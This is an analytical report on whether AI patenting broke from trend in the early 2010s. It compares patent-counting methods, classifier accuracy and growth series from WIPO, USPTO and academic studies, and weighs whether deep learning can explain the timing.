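# Did deep learning cause a break in AI patenting in the early 2010s? The evidence across technology classes and countries

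## What would count as a break in AI patenting?

An artificial-intelligence (AI) patent protects an invention that uses or improves AI, such as a speech recogniser or the vision system of a self-driving car. Inventors have applied for AI patents since the 1950s, and have filed far more applications since about 2010. The *Technology Trends* report from the United Nations agency for intellectual property (WIPO, 2019) counted nearly 340,000 AI inventions, more than half of them published since 2013. Many authors attribute the increase to deep learning, a method of training computer programs on large amounts of data, which became famous in late 2012.

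Whether deep learning could have caused a break depends on when the growth rate of AI patenting changed. If it changed in 2010, deep learning's famous success came too late to have caused it. If it changed around 2015, the timing fits. If patenting grew at the same percentage rate throughout, there was no break to explain.

### From filing to grant

A patent is a government-granted right to stop others from making, using or selling an invention without permission, usually for 20 years from filing. In return, the inventor has to disclose how the invention works. Researchers count the resulting documents, which record who invented it, who applied, where and when, and what it does, but not whether anyone ever built or sold it. The OECD's *Patent Statistics Manual* (2009), a guide to this kind of counting, calls patent data a uniquely detailed source on inventive activity but also warns of "several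 weaknesses".

Every successful application has a filing date, a publication date and a grant date, which can be years apart. *Electric vehicle battery monitoring system* (Juang, Yan and colleagues, 2019) describes a device that predicts the temperature and then the voltage of an electric car's battery. The US patent office received the application on 23 September 2016, published it on 29 March 2018 and granted the patent on 22 January 2019. The same invention therefore counts towards 2016, 2018 or 2019, depending on which date a study uses. The gap between filing and grant is longer than the gap between a break in 2010 and the events of 2012.

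Most studies of timing use the filing year because it is closest to the invention. *The "Gold Rush" in AI and Robotics Patenting Activity* (Guidetti, Leoncini and Macaluso, 2026), which tests AI and robot patents for breaks, is one example. But an invention can have more than one filing date. Applications are usually published 18 months after the earliest filing that the applicant relies on, which may be a provisional application, a placeholder that secures a date. *Semantic segmentation to identify and treat plants in a field* (Polzounov, Ostrowski and colleagues, 2020), a patent on a weed-spraying machine, had a provisional filing in May 2018 and a full one that September. The application was published in November 2019, 18 months after the provisional filing but less than 15 months after the full one. The economist Gaétan de Rassenfosse and co-authors warn that patent counts can vary "to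 a very large extent" with choices such as which date to use.

The 18-month wait also distorts the end of every patent series. Guidetti and colleagues took their data from the spring 2021 edition of PATSTAT, the worldwide database of the European Patent Office (EPO). An application first filed in December 2019 would normally become public in June 2021, too late for that edition. The count for 2019 therefore falls even if inventors filed more than ever. Statisticians call this effect truncation, and the three economists deal with it by ending their series in 2018. Counts of granted patents need to end even earlier, because a patent can take longer to be granted than to be published. The battery monitor, for example, took 28 months from filing to grant. *Nowcasting patent indicators*, an OECD study, puts the delay at more than five years for some indicators. A researcher who ignores truncation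 can miss a late acceleration or report a slump that didn't happen.

Inventors often seek protection for one invention in several countries, which requires a separate application in each. According to WIPO, applicants take a third of AI applications to further jurisdictions after the first filing, and 8% to five or more. A count of applications would therefore rise if companies filed abroad more often, even if they had no more inventions to protect. To avoid this, most researchers count patent families, where a family is the set of all filings that protect the same invention. Under the definition on the EPO's *DOCDB simple patent family* page, all members must share exactly the same priorities, meaning the first filings on which they rest. The EPO's *Patent families* page also describes an extended family, which groups filings with similar rather than identical content. *Insight into different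 types of patent families*, another OECD study, found that the main definitions gave identical results for about 75% of families dating from the 1990s.

### One invention, several technology classes

Patent offices sort inventions by subject so that examiners can find earlier work. The scheme that matters here is the Cooperative Patent Classification (CPC), which the EPO runs jointly with the US office. The EPO's *Cooperative Patent Classification (CPC)* page lists about 250,000 entries under nine sections:

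| Section | Subject |
|---|---|
| A | Human necessities, including farming and medicine |
| B | Operations and transport |
| C | Chemistry and metallurgy |
| D | Textiles and paper |
| E | Fixed constructions |
| F | Mechanical engineering, lighting, heating, weapons |
| G | Physics, including computing |
| H | Electricity |
| Y | Tags for new technologies and for those that span several sections |

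An invention can have codes from several sections, and AI inventions often do. The battery monitor has a code in B for electric vehicles, codes in G for neural networks and electrical measurement, codes in H for battery circuits, and codes in Y for cleaner transport. The weed sprayer falls under A for its farming machinery and G for its image analysis.

This overlap makes it harder to judge whether all technologies sped up together. If every code counts, the battery monitor adds one patent to each of four sections. A break in the same year in B, G, H and Y could mean that four technologies accelerated independently, or that carmakers began to file many patents like this one, which would raise all four counts. Section Y is the clearest case of overlap, since the Cooperative Patent Classification's *General tagging of new technological developments* reserves two of its classes, Y02 and Y04,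 for documents that already have a code elsewhere.

### Neural networks before and after 2012

Machine learning covers methods by which a program improves from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. One such method is the neural network, which consists of layers of simple units. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies them by adjustable weights, adds them up and passes on a result. During training, the computer repeatedly compares the network's output with the right answer for many examples and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Deep learning is machine learning with networks of many layers. DTN/Progressive Farmer's *Smarter Than Weeds* (2018) describes an early farm version from the company behind the weed-sprayer patent, in which cameras on a tractor feed a 50-layer network that separates cotton plants from everything else in the row.

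Researchers built simple neural networks in the 1950s and trained networks with several layers in the 1980s, so a patent from 1995 can mention one without having anything to do with the later boom. Deep networks still lacked data and computing power. In 2009 Fei-Fei Li and colleagues presented ImageNet, a collection of millions of labeled photographs. In an annual contest that began in 2010, programs sorted such photographs into 1,000 categories. AlexNet, a deep network from the University of Toronto, won in the autumn of 2012. Its five best guesses missed the right label for about 15% of the pictures, compared with 26% for the runner-up.

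Deep networks had done well before AlexNet, notably in speech recognition, but AlexNet persuaded most of the field. A company that learned of the result in October 2012 still had to hire people, build something and draft an application, so few patents influenced by AlexNet can have been filed before 2013. Published accounts differ on whether the upturn came before then. WIPO puts the upsurge in patent applications about 12 years after a boom in scientific papers that began around 2001, which gives roughly 2013. Guidetti and colleagues describe breaks in 2010 and 2011.

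### Why a steep chart proves nothing

A structural break is a lasting change, at an identifiable date, in the level or growth rate of a series. Guidetti and colleagues define it more loosely, as "an abrupt change in the profile of a time series". They don't specify what changed or whether the change lasted, and both matter when identifying a cause.

Steady growth can look very much like a break. Imagine a technology with 100 patents in 1980 and growth of exactly 15% a year ever after. The numbers are invented, and nothing happens in this series at any date:

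| Year | Patents filed | Increase over the decade | Logarithm (base 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 100 | – | 2.00 |
| 1990 | 405 | 305 | 2.61 |
| 2000 | 1,637 | 1,232 | 3.21 |
| 2010 | 6,621 | 4,984 | 3.82 |
| 2020 | 26,786 | 20,165 | 4.43 |

On an ordinary chart, where equal heights stand for equal numbers of patents, the apparent date of a take-off depends on where the data end. The curve stays in the bottom quarter of the chart for the first thirty years and rises through the rest in the last ten, so most people would say that the technology took off around 2010. If the same chart ended in 2000, the take-off would seem to come around 1990.

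A logarithmic scale removes the illusion, because equal vertical distances on it represent equal percentage changes. The last column rises by about 0.61 every decade, so it plots as a straight line. A change in the growth rate would bend that line.

The same arithmetic applies to WIPO's finding that more than half of all AI inventions had come out since 2013. In any series that has always grown by 15% a year, the latest five years contain just over half of everything ever filed. A reader in 2018 should therefore expect WIPO's figure from steady growth at that rate, so the figure can't show whether there was a break.

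Three kinds of change can alter the slope or level of the trend line, and they suggest different causes. If inventors filed 1,000 AI patents in 2010, growth of 15% a year would bring annual filings to 2,011 by 2015.

- **A jump in level.** Filings in 2011 come in 30% above the old path, and growth then returns to 15%. The count in 2015 is 2,615. On the logarithmic chart the line steps up and runs on parallel to its old course.
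- **A change in growth rate.** Growth doubles to 30% from 2011 and stays there. The count in 2015 is 3,713, and the gap from the old path widens every year. The line has a corner.
- **A gradual acceleration.** Growth creeps up by three points a year, from 18% in 2011 to 30% in 2015. The count in 2015 is 2,923. The line curves upward and has no corner at all.

If patenting grows at a steady rate, log *y* = *a* + *bt*, where *y* is the number of patents in year *t*. A jump in patenting changes *a*, a switch to a new growth rate changes *b* at one date, and a gradual acceleration raises *b* over time. A gradual acceleration has no break date, although a procedure that looks for abrupt changes in slope may well report one.

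A jump in the level of patenting often comes from an administrative change. Under a 1999 law, the US patent office (USPTO) began to publish most applications after 18 months, whereas before it had published only granted patents. The change applied to applications filed from 29 November 2000, according to BlueIron IP's *MPEP § 901.03*, an annotated copy of the US examiners' manual. Counts of published US documents by filing date therefore tend to jump at that point, even if American inventors were no more active than before. A new technique that spreads from firm to firm should instead raise growth for some years, probably gradually.

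### Four claims that need different evidence

The usual account of the AI patent boom combines four claims: that AI patenting sped up, that it did so at a definite date, that this happened in all technology classes and countries, and that deep learning was the reason. Guidetti and colleagues come close to making all four in one sentence, where they write that breaks "cluster tightly around 2010–2011 across most technological sections" and are "consistent with the diffusion of modern AI techniques". They apply this both to robots that use AI and to core AI, their term for AI patents apart from robots. But according to the headings of their results table, core AI has a break in those years in only two of seven sections. They are more careful about causes in their conclusion, where they write that the results document shared long-run movements but "do not identify their underlying determinants".

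Comparing percentage growth rates before and after the early 2010s is enough to show that AI patenting sped up, provided the same method is used to identify AI patents throughout. AI patenting should also be compared with patenting overall, since patenting of every kind has grown. According to WIPO, patenting across all technologies grew 10% a year between 2013 and 2016, so AI patenting that grew at that rate would only have kept pace with the rest.

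Giving the break a definite date requires more evidence. The researcher has to show that a trend line that bends sharply at that date fits the data better than either a smooth curve or the random wandering common in economic series. The date also needs a margin of error. If the data are consistent with any year from 2009 to 2014, the researcher can't use the date to distinguish a cause in 2010 from one in 2012. Finally, the date should hold up under small changes to the data, such as adding or dropping a year at the end of the series.

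A world total can't show whether the change was general, because it can accelerate when none of its parts does. Suppose one country files 20% of all AI patents and grows by 50% a year, while everyone else grows by 10%. Total growth rises from 18% in the first year to 32% in the sixth, only because the faster-growing country makes up more of the total. So each class and each country needs its own series and its own break date. The country series also need a rule for assigning patents to countries. If an American company files in Beijing, the patent belongs to China by filing office and to the United States by applicant.

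The claim that deep learning caused the break is the hardest to establish. A contest in 2012 can't explain patents from 2010, but even a rise that came after the contest could have other causes, since much else happened in those years. What the patents describe is better evidence. If deep learning drove the rise, the extra patents should mostly use deep networks or build directly on them, and the number of other AI patents should keep growing at roughly its old rate. The rise should also start earlier and be stronger in fields with large stores of labelled data, such as image recognition, than in fields without them.

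## Which patents count as AI patents, and can the counting create a break?

Patent offices don't label applications as AI, so every series of AI patents depends on a rule for identifying them. Researchers search for keywords, look up classification codes, follow citations to AI science, or train a program on examples. These rules select very different patents, but for dating a break, this matters mainly when the share of AI patents a rule finds changes over time. A rule that always finds half of them still gives the right growth rate, while one that finds half in 2005 and three quarters in 2015 overstates growth.

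### Words, codes and citations

In a keyword search, the researcher lists terms, decides which parts of each patent to search, and counts every patent with a match. One widely used list, by the economists Iain Cockburn, Rebecca Henderson and Scott Stern, has about forty terms, including "neural network", "pattern recognition" and "computer vision".

Which part of a patent researchers search matters as much as which terms they search for. Cockburn and co-authors searched titles. The titles "Electric vehicle battery monitoring system" and "Semantic segmentation to identify and treat plants in a field" contain none of their terms, so a title search misses both the battery monitor and the weed sprayer described earlier. Searching the full text finds more such patents, but it also includes patents that mention machine learning once in a list of options.

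A code search uses the classifications that patent offices have already assigned. The researcher lists the CPC codes that cover AI and counts every patent with at least one of them. The battery monitor has a code for neural networks, so this method finds it whatever its title. D'Alessandro (2025) points out in *A Deep Learning procedure for the identification of Artificial Intelligence technologies* that code searches tend to miss AI patents because codes lag behind new technology, while keyword searches tend to include other patents because they ignore context.

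WIPO combined the two. Under its rule a patent counts as AI if it meets any one of these conditions:

- It has a code specific to AI.
- Its title, abstract or claims (the numbered sentences that define what the patent protects) contain a term specific to AI.
- Those same parts contain a more general computing or mathematical term, and the patent also has a code from a broader list.

Researchers can also identify AI patents by their citations, without relying on the patents' wording. Hötte, Tarannum and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence as a General Purpose Technology with Patent Data*, count a US patent as AI if it cites at least one scientific paper from the field of AI. But only about a third of the US patents granted in 2019 cited any science, and the method can't identify AI patents among the rest. The count can also rise simply because applicants and examiners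 cite more papers.

### Classifiers that learn from examples

The remaining method is to give a program examples of AI patents and of other patents, and let it work out the difference. The US patent office built its AI Patent Dataset this way. Toole, Pairolero and colleagues (2020), in *Inventing AI*, describe the original version, which divides AI into eight technologies, among them machine learning, vision, speech, and planning and control. For machine learning, the steps were as follows:

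1. **Seeds.** The team collected 959 documents that several classification systems all placed under machine learning. A document here is a granted patent or a published application.
2. **Expansion.** They added the seeds' patent families, the documents linked to those by citation, and everything under codes at least 50 times as common among the seeds as among patents in general. This gave 61,079 documents. A second round of citations added 470,598.
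3. **Counter-examples.** From the 11.2 million documents outside both rounds, they drew 15,000 at random. Documents so remote from the seeds were unlikely to concern machine learning.
4. **Training.** They trained a neural network to tell seeds from counter-examples by their abstracts, claims and citations.
5. **Prediction.** They ran the network on all 11.7 million documents, which gave each a probability of being about machine learning. Those at 50% or above passed.

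The team did the same for the other seven technologies and counted a document as AI if it passed for any of the eight. In total, 1.26 million documents passed, nearly 11% of the collection. Fewer than 150,000 passed as machine learning, compared with 769,000 as planning and control. So "AI" in this dataset covers much more than the methods that became famous after 2012.

The team tested the result by asking patent examiners to judge 368 documents from outside the training data. Two examiners looked at each document, and a third settled any disagreement. They concluded that 40 concerned AI. The usual measures of success are precision, the share of flagged documents that are about AI, and recall, the share of AI documents that get flagged. The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), and is low if either is low.

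| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual examiners, against the settled verdict | 35% | 82% | 0.49 |
| USPTO classifier | 41% | 38% | 0.39 |
| WIPO's search, recreated | 67% | 10% | 0.17 |
| Cockburn and co-authors' search, recreated | – | 0% | 0.00 |

Even specialists did poorly, which suggests that much of the difficulty is in defining an AI patent, not in the software. The comparison understates how well the two searches perform, because the 368 documents exclude the seeds, which are the clearest cases. In a separate sample of 216 seeds, WIPO's search found 136. Also, 40 AI documents spread over four decades are far too few to tell whether the classifier's accuracy changed over time, which anyone looking for a break would need to know.

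Pairolero, Giczy and colleagues (2025), in *The artificial intelligence patent dataset (AIPD) 2023 update*, rebuilt the classifier around BERT for Patents, a language model trained on more than 100 million patent publications. They also added harder training examples, including 1,147 documents that a preliminary model could not clearly classify as AI or non-AI. The update classifies about 50% more documents as AI each year than the original did.

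The two versions also class different documents as AI. Of the 2.6 million documents published up to 2020 that at least one version classed as AI, the two disagreed on 55%. Few of these disagreements were close calls. In about 42% of those over machine learning, one version rated the document almost certain to qualify and the other almost certain not to. When the team checked 30 disputed documents by hand for AI of any kind, the update had a precision of 68% and a recall of 79%, against 50% and 21% for the original. All 30 were published in 2019, so the check doesn't show which version is better on patents from 1995 or 2010.

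D'Alessandro chose seeds by their words instead of their codes, using 221 terms drawn from 2.4 million scientific papers from 1990 to 2023. Each term had a weight of 0.5, 0.75 or 1, depending on how specific it is to AI. A seed patent needed at least one term with a weight of 1 in its title or abstract, and it had to repeat its AI terms often enough to rule out a passing mention. D'Alessandro then expanded the set in two rounds, drew 35,000 counter-examples and trained two classifiers, also based on BERT for Patents. One covers learning and symbolic systems, and the other covers robotics and autonomous systems.

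On test data they reached F1 scores of 0.958 and 0.951, about twice the US examiners' scores, but on a much easier test. The test data came from the same pools as the training data, so nearly every patent in it was either clearly AI or clearly unrelated to AI. D'Alessandro acknowledges that borderline cases were scarce.

The published error counts allow a rough estimate of how many applications were wrongly accepted outside the test. In the test, the classifier for learning systems wrongly accepted 53 of 5,250 counter-examples, or 1%. It then accepted 171,000 of the 3.6 million applications in the second round of expansion. If the 1% error rate held there, roughly 35,000 of those acceptances, a fifth, were mistakes. The true share is probably higher, since these applications are closer to AI than the counter-examples were.

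### Four definitions, one set of patents

Hötte and colleagues applied four definitions of an AI patent to all US patents granted between 1990 and 2019. The definitions were based on keywords, science citations, WIPO's rule and the original USPTO classifier. For the first, they used the keyword list of Cockburn and colleagues but searched the whole text of each patent. The table shows the number of patents in each set and its average annual growth.

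| Definition | Patents | 1990–1999 | 2000–2009 | 2010–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 67,187 | 21% | 6% | 22% |
| Science citations | 178,004 | 26% | 10% | 11% |
| WIPO | 158,652 | 16% | 9% | 18% |
| USPTO classifier | 595,047 | 20% | 9% | 12% |
| All US patents | – | 6% | 1% | 8% |

The four definitions together cover 735,565 patents, but only 10,859 of these, or 1.5%, meet all four (the paper prints 1.36%, which doesn't match its own figures). For any two definitions, at most about a fifth of the patents covered by either are covered by both. Differences in size explain part of this. The USPTO set is nine times as large as the keyword set, so their overlap would be only 11% even if the USPTO set contained every keyword patent. But size doesn't explain all of it, because only one in six patents in the keyword set, the smallest, is also in all three others.

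Whether growth rates suggest a break depends on how AI patents are counted. The annual growth rate of AI patenting more than tripled from the 2000s to the 2010s when counted by keywords, doubled under WIPO's rule, and barely changed when counted by science citations. Growth in patenting overall also rose, from 1% to 8% a year. AI's lead over that overall rate widened from 5 percentage points to 14 by keywords and from 8 to 10 under WIPO's rule, but it shrank from 9 to 3 by science citations and from 8 to 4 by the USPTO classifier. A researcher using either of the last two series could reasonably conclude that nothing special happened to AI patenting in the 2010s.

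These gaps may be partly due to chance. Each decade has only about ten annual growth rates, and they vary widely. The paper's table of significance tests shows no reliable difference in growth between any two AI definitions, but with so few observations, the tests would detect only very large differences. The counts also use grant years, so many of the patents counted in 2010 or 2011 were filed in the 2000s.

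Totals from separate studies are harder still to compare, because the periods differ as well as the definitions. The economist Giacomo Damioli and co-authors, whose keyword list was the starting point for D’Alessandro's, have the smallest of three recent totals:

| Study | Years | Patent families | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damioli and co-authors | 2000–2016 | 101,594 | 5,976 |
| Guidetti and colleagues | 1980–2019 | 257,680 | 6,442 |
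| D’Alessandro | 1980–2021 | 479,216 | 11,410 |

Counts also depend on which patent offices they cover. Guidetti and colleagues used the worldwide PATSTAT database. D'Alessandro did too, but kept only patent families with at least one filing at the US office, the EPO or WIPO. That rule leaves out inventions protected only at home in China, Japan or South Korea, yet D'Alessandro's total is still the largest of the three.

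### How a change in accuracy becomes a break

A little algebra shows when counting errors matter. Suppose there are *N* true AI patents in a year and a method flags *M*. The number it flags correctly is recall × *N*, and it is also precision × *M*. Therefore

*M* = *N* × recall ÷ precision.

Pairolero and colleagues use this identity to find a cut-off that gives the correct total, but it is just as useful for studying trends. On a logarithmic chart, a constant ratio of recall to precision shifts the whole line up or down, so the ratio affects the slope only if it changes over time.

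Suppose AI patenting grows at a steady 15% a year, precision stays constant, and recall climbs from 40% in 2012 to 60% in 2016. The measured series then grows 27% a year for those four years, after which its growth returns to 15%. Someone whose data ended in 2016 would wrongly conclude that AI patenting had accelerated sharply from 2012.

The phrase "deep learning" was rare in patents before 2012. A count based on that phrase alone would take off soon afterwards, even if inventors had only renamed what they were already doing. More generally, a list of mostly recent search terms misses many early AI patents and so exaggerates any acceleration. An old list understates it, because it misses inventions described in newer language.

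D'Alessandro guarded against this by mining the scientific papers in four separate periods, so that the many recent papers wouldn't crowd out older vocabulary. But the weights reintroduce some of the bias. "Deep learning" and "neural net" have full weight, while "speech recognition" and "hidden Markov model", the name of an older statistical technique, have a weight of only 0.75. A patent on a 2018 speech recogniser with a neural network can therefore be a seed, but one on a 1998 recogniser built on hidden Markov models can't unless its title or abstract also contains a full-weight term. The classifier may still pick up the older patent, since a substantial share of the patents it accepts contain none of the 221 terms.

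Researchers can correct for new vocabulary in a keyword count by removing the newer terms and counting again. Hötte and colleagues found that "machine learning", "neural network", "robot" and "pattern recognition" are enough to identify most of the patents in their keyword set. All four terms were in use well before 2012, so new vocabulary is probably not the main reason that series grew so fast in the 2010s.

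"Machine learning" is an old term, but it became much more attractive to use. A drafter who wrote "statistical model" in 2008 might write "machine learning" in 2016 for the same technique. This relabelling would tend to produce a break shortly after 2012, when a break caused by deep learning would also be expected, so the two are hard to distinguish. Relabelling is a poor explanation for a break in 2010.

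Hötte and colleagues raise the possibility that hype affects how applicants describe inventions, but they don't measure it. They add that examiners review the key sections of a patent carefully. This only partly addresses the concern, because the search Hötte and colleagues use also covers the description, where a drafter can easily name machine learning as one option among many. Searching only the claims would be a stricter test.

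Another check is to compare the keyword series with one that doesn't depend on wording. The number of patents that cite AI science grew half as fast in the 2010s as the number that use AI terms. Relabelling would produce that gap, but so would a shift towards practical inventions that cite no papers. To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to read random samples of patents from before and after 2012.

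Patent offices create a class only once there are enough inventions to put in it, and then move older patents into it. Lafond and Kim (2018) found in *Long-run dynamics of the U.S. patent classification system* that 40% of the US patents granted in 1976 are now in a different main class from their original one. Artificial intelligence, class 706 in the old US system, is one of their examples of a new class.

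The history of class 706 therefore depends on how researchers count patents. If they count by the class each patent had when granted, the series starts from zero in the year the class opened, which looks like a break. Counting by current class adds the earlier patents that the office reclassified, but any it missed make early patenting look too low and later growth too fast. Lafond and Kim compare this second approach to viewing the past through "today's glasses". The US office has since replaced its classification system with the CPC, so class 706 stops receiving new patents and AI patenting falsely appears to collapse.

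The CPC also changes over time. When Pairolero and colleagues looked for seed patents from after 2019, they found that many of the AI codes in the original queries no longer existed, and had to write new queries. Researchers who find a break in a code-based series should compare its date with the dates when offices introduced or retired the codes, and check whether the break appears under both the original and the current classification.

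A classifier trained mostly on recent patents may miss AI patents written in the language of the 1980s and 1990s, which would make early counts too low and growth too high. The 2023 update is open to this risk. About 90% of its 1,147 borderline examples date from 2018, and the team gave each group of examples roughly equal influence in training. The 31 borderline documents on machine learning therefore counted about as much as all 1,045 seeds.

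Pairolero and colleagues compared the two versions by finding the probability cut-off at which the update flags as many documents as the original does at 35%, the level where the original's precision and recall were equal. This cut-off was 81% for 2000 to 2014 and 90% from 2017 onwards, so no single cut-off makes the two series match. If it were fixed at 81%, the updated series would follow the original until 2014 and then rise above it. A researcher could therefore find an acceleration in the mid-2010s in one version but not the other.

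The newer version may well be right if the original missed recent kinds of AI, but it may also flag too much recent text. Finding out would require hand-labelled samples of equal size from each period, with precision and recall reported for each period.

A definition of AI that is too broad can also hide a real break. Machine learning accounts for only 12% of the documents that the original USPTO classifier marks as AI. If machine-learning patents doubled in a year and nothing else changed, the AI total would rise by at most 12%, no more than its usual annual growth in the 2010s. The dataset scores each of the eight technologies separately, so a researcher can test for a break in machine learning alone.

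## When did AI patenting speed up, and by how much?

Dating a change in growth requires annual counts that use the same definition throughout. Damioli, Van Roy and colleagues (2024) published such a series for 2000 to 2016 in *Is Artificial Intelligence Generating a New Paradigm?*. They searched the titles and abstracts of patents worldwide for AI terms, grouped the matches into families, and linked the families to records of the companies, universities and other bodies that had applied. They then counted the other patent filings of those 23,915 applicants to compare with the AI count.

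| Year | AI families | Change on year before | Other families, same applicants | AI families per 1,000 others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 2,372 | – | 343,771 | 7 |
| 2001 | 2,715 | +14.5% | 352,847 | 8 |
| 2002 | 2,704 | −0.4% | 347,394 | 8 |
| 2003 | 2,777 | +2.7% | 349,223 | 8 |
| 2004 | 2,848 | +2.6% | 370,073 | 8 |
| 2005 | 3,220 | +13.1% | 382,250 | 8 |
| 2006 | 3,603 | +11.9% | 372,544 | 10 |
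| 2007 | 3,866 | +7.3% | 375,901 | 10 |
| 2008 | 4,515 | +16.8% | 385,425 | 12 |
| 2009 | 4,803 | +6.4% | 359,245 | 13 |
| 2010 | 5,595 | +16.5% | 373,957 | 15 |
| 2011 | 6,668 | +19.2% | 390,467 | 17 |
| 2012 | 8,301 | +24.5% | 419,099 | 20 |
| 2013 | 9,038 | +8.9% | 420,946 | 21 |
| 2014 | 10,122 | +12.0% | 411,022 | 25 |
| 2015 | 14,242 | +40.7% | 425,432 | 33 |
| 2016 (truncated) | 14,205 | −0.3% | 402,193 | 35 |

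The apparent standstill in 2016 is probably due to missing data. The data come from the spring 2018 edition of PATSTAT, which was too early to include many applications filed late in 2016. The applicants' other patents fell by 5.5% that year, as we would expect if late filings were missing. The last reliable year is therefore 2015.

### Growth before and after 2010

Between 2000 and 2005 the number of AI families rose from 2,372 to 3,220. The average growth per year is the fifth root of the ratio, minus one:

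(3,220 ÷ 2,372)^(1/5) − 1 = 6.3%

The same calculation gives growth of 11.7% a year for 2005 to 2010 and 20.5% for 2010 to 2015. Patenting doubles in about 11 years at 6.3% a year, in just over six years at 11.7%, and in less than four at 20.5%.

Growth therefore nearly doubled in the mid-2000s, several years before AlexNet, and rose again in the 2010s. If growth had stayed at 6.3% after 2005, applicants would have filed about 5,900 AI families in 2015. With growth of 11.7% from 2005 onwards, they would have filed about 9,700. They actually filed 14,242. So the speed-up of the mid-2000s added about 3,800 families to the 2015 count, and the speed-up after 2010 added about 4,500 more.

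That second figure depends heavily on 2015, when filings grew by 41%. They had grown by about 22% a year in 2011 and 2012, and by only 10% a year in 2013 and 2014. If the last period ended in 2014, its average growth would be 16.0% a year instead of 20.5%, and the speed-up after 2010 would account for only 1,400 of 2014's 10,122 families.

Few patents influenced by AlexNet can date from before 2013, so AlexNet explains little of the rapid growth in 2011 and 2012. Growth was slower in 2013 and 2014, the first two years in which AlexNet could have made a difference. The jump in 2015 does fit the timing of an AlexNet effect. It came from a 44% rise in the number of applicants, from 3,660 to 5,279, while the average number of AI families per applicant fell slightly. A formal break test has little data to work with, because the series has only 16 reliable years and possible turning points in 2005,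 2010 and 2015.

A few large companies that changed their filing habits can't have produced most of the rise. Damioli and colleagues found 338% more AI applicants and 276% more AI patent families in 2011–2016 than in 2000–2005, and the average applicant filed about a quarter fewer families. From 2006 onwards, more than half of each year's AI applicants were filing their first AI patent, and by the mid-2010s nearly 70% were. The 50 most active applicants filed about half of all AI families in the early 2000s but less than 30% by the mid-2010s.

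The applicants' other patents rose by only 15% over the same interval. The two periods are 11 years apart, so this is about 1.3% a year, compared with 12.8% for AI patents. A general increase in these applicants' patenting therefore explains very little of the growth in AI patents.

Measured against those other patents, the larger speed-up came in the mid-2000s:

| Period | AI families, per year | Other families, per year | Difference, in percentage points |
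|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2005 | +6.3% | +2.1% | 4.2 |
| 2005–2010 | +11.7% | −0.4% | 12.1 |
| 2010–2015 | +20.5% | +2.6% | 17.9 |

AI's lead widened by about 8 points in the mid-2000s and by about 6 points after 2010. The comparison is imperfect because the two groups of patents come largely from different kinds of applicant. In 2016, applicants founded since 2000 filed 55% of the AI families but only 25% of the others. Young companies tend to grow quickly whatever they invent, so the comparison makes AI look somewhat more exceptional than it was. The company records also underrepresent American applicants, although Damioli and colleagues checked that the best-known American AI companies are in the data.

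### World totals

The *Technology Trends* report from WIPO covers more applicants and identifies AI patents by classification codes as well as words. It gives larger numbers and a sharper change. Patent offices published 8,515 new AI families in 2006, 12,473 in 2011 and 55,660 in 2017. Growth averaged 8% a year up to 2011 and 28% a year after that. (The report's list of key findings puts the increase between 2011 and 2017 at 6.5-fold. Its own counts give 4.5-fold for those years, and 6.5-fold is the increase since 2006.)

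WIPO dates the acceleration to 2012, based on publication years. Because of the 18-month delay between filing and publication, the families published in 2012 were mostly filed between mid-2010 and mid-2011. By filing date, the WIPO acceleration begins before AlexNet won its contest in 2012, and at about the same time as the fast growth of 2011 and 2012 in the Damioli series.

Publication years do avoid truncation, since every document published in 2017 was public by the end of that year.

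WIPO counted 9,567 machine learning patent families filed in 2013 and 20,195 filed in 2016, which is growth of 28% a year. Patent applications in all technologies grew by 10% a year over the same period. The true rate for machine learning was probably higher, because the 2016 count is incomplete. WIPO treats 2016 as its last full year, but it extracted the data on 31 March 2018, when most applications first filed in the last three months of 2016 had not yet been published.

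Machine learning filings were growing almost as fast before 2013. According to WIPO, they grew by an average of 26% a year from 2011 to 2016. At that rate, the 20,195 filings in 2016 imply about 6,400 in 2011, and growth of about 23% a year from then to the 9,567 filed in 2013. Computer vision, the application that appears in half of all AI patents, followed a similar pattern. Its filings grew by 23% a year from 2011 to 2016 and 24% a year from 2013 to 2016, which implies a little over 20% a year before 2013. These are estimates from rounded averages, but a large change of pace in 2013 would have left a wider gap between the 2011–2016 and 2013–2016 averages.

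WIPO found that the number of scientific papers on AI grew by 8% a year from 1996 to 2001 and by 18% a year from 2002 to 2007, but by less than 6% a year from 2012 to 2017, when patents were growing fastest. The ratio of papers to patent families fell from 8:1 in 2010 to 3:1 in 2016. WIPO's report places the patent boom about 12 years after the boom in papers in its executive summary, but about 10 years after in its main text. That difference would be enough to shift the start of the patent boom from 2013 to 2011, so the lag is too imprecise to date it.

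D'Alessandro also gives two dates. In the body of the paper, D'Alessandro writes that AI patenting rose steadily from the early 2000s and accelerated sharply after 2010, but the abstract dates the sharp change to after 2012 and attributes it to the "Deep Learning Revolution". Both statements describe a chart of patent families by year of earliest filing, and neither rests on a test. They may refer to different parts of the chart. Families in learning and symbolic systems pull ahead of those in robotics and autonomous systems between 2013 and 2015. The number of families that belong to both groups, such as self-driving vehicles that learn from data, grew modestly until 2010. From 2013 or 2014 it more than tripled within five years, which requires average growth of at least 25% a year.

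So the total may have started growing faster around 2010, and the overlap between learning and robotics a few years later. D'Alessandro attributes most of the decline in 2020 and 2021 to truncation, though the pandemic may have contributed.

### Why broad definitions give slower growth

Some counts of AI patents have risen much more slowly. Fang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Patents in the United States and China*, trained a classifier on the US patent office's examples and applied it to about 7.7 million US patents granted from 1976 to 2023, of which it marked 876,668 as AI. By this count, AI made up 15% of US patents granted in 2014 and 21% in 2023, so AI patenting grew on average only about 4% a year faster than US patenting as a whole. The US office's own classifier also shows only modest growth in the 2010s.

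Fang and colleagues define AI more broadly than WIPO does, which probably explains much of the gap between these figures and WIPO's. WIPO's 340,000 AI families are 0.6% of all patent families in its database, whereas Fang and colleagues class more than a tenth of all US patents since 1976 as AI. They count 48,197 American AI patents for 2023 alone. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly collection of AI statistics, gives about 16,000 for the United States in 2024. A definition that covers a fifth of current patents must include a great deal of ordinary computing and control technology, where patenting grows at a normal rate.

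A broad definition of AI patents can show much slower growth than a narrow one, even when both counts are correct. For example, a narrow definition might find 1,000 patents in a year, a number that grows by 20% a year. A broad definition might find the same 1,000 plus 9,000 others whose number grows by 2% a year. In the first year, the narrow count would rise by 200, or 20%, and the broad count by 380, or 3.8%.

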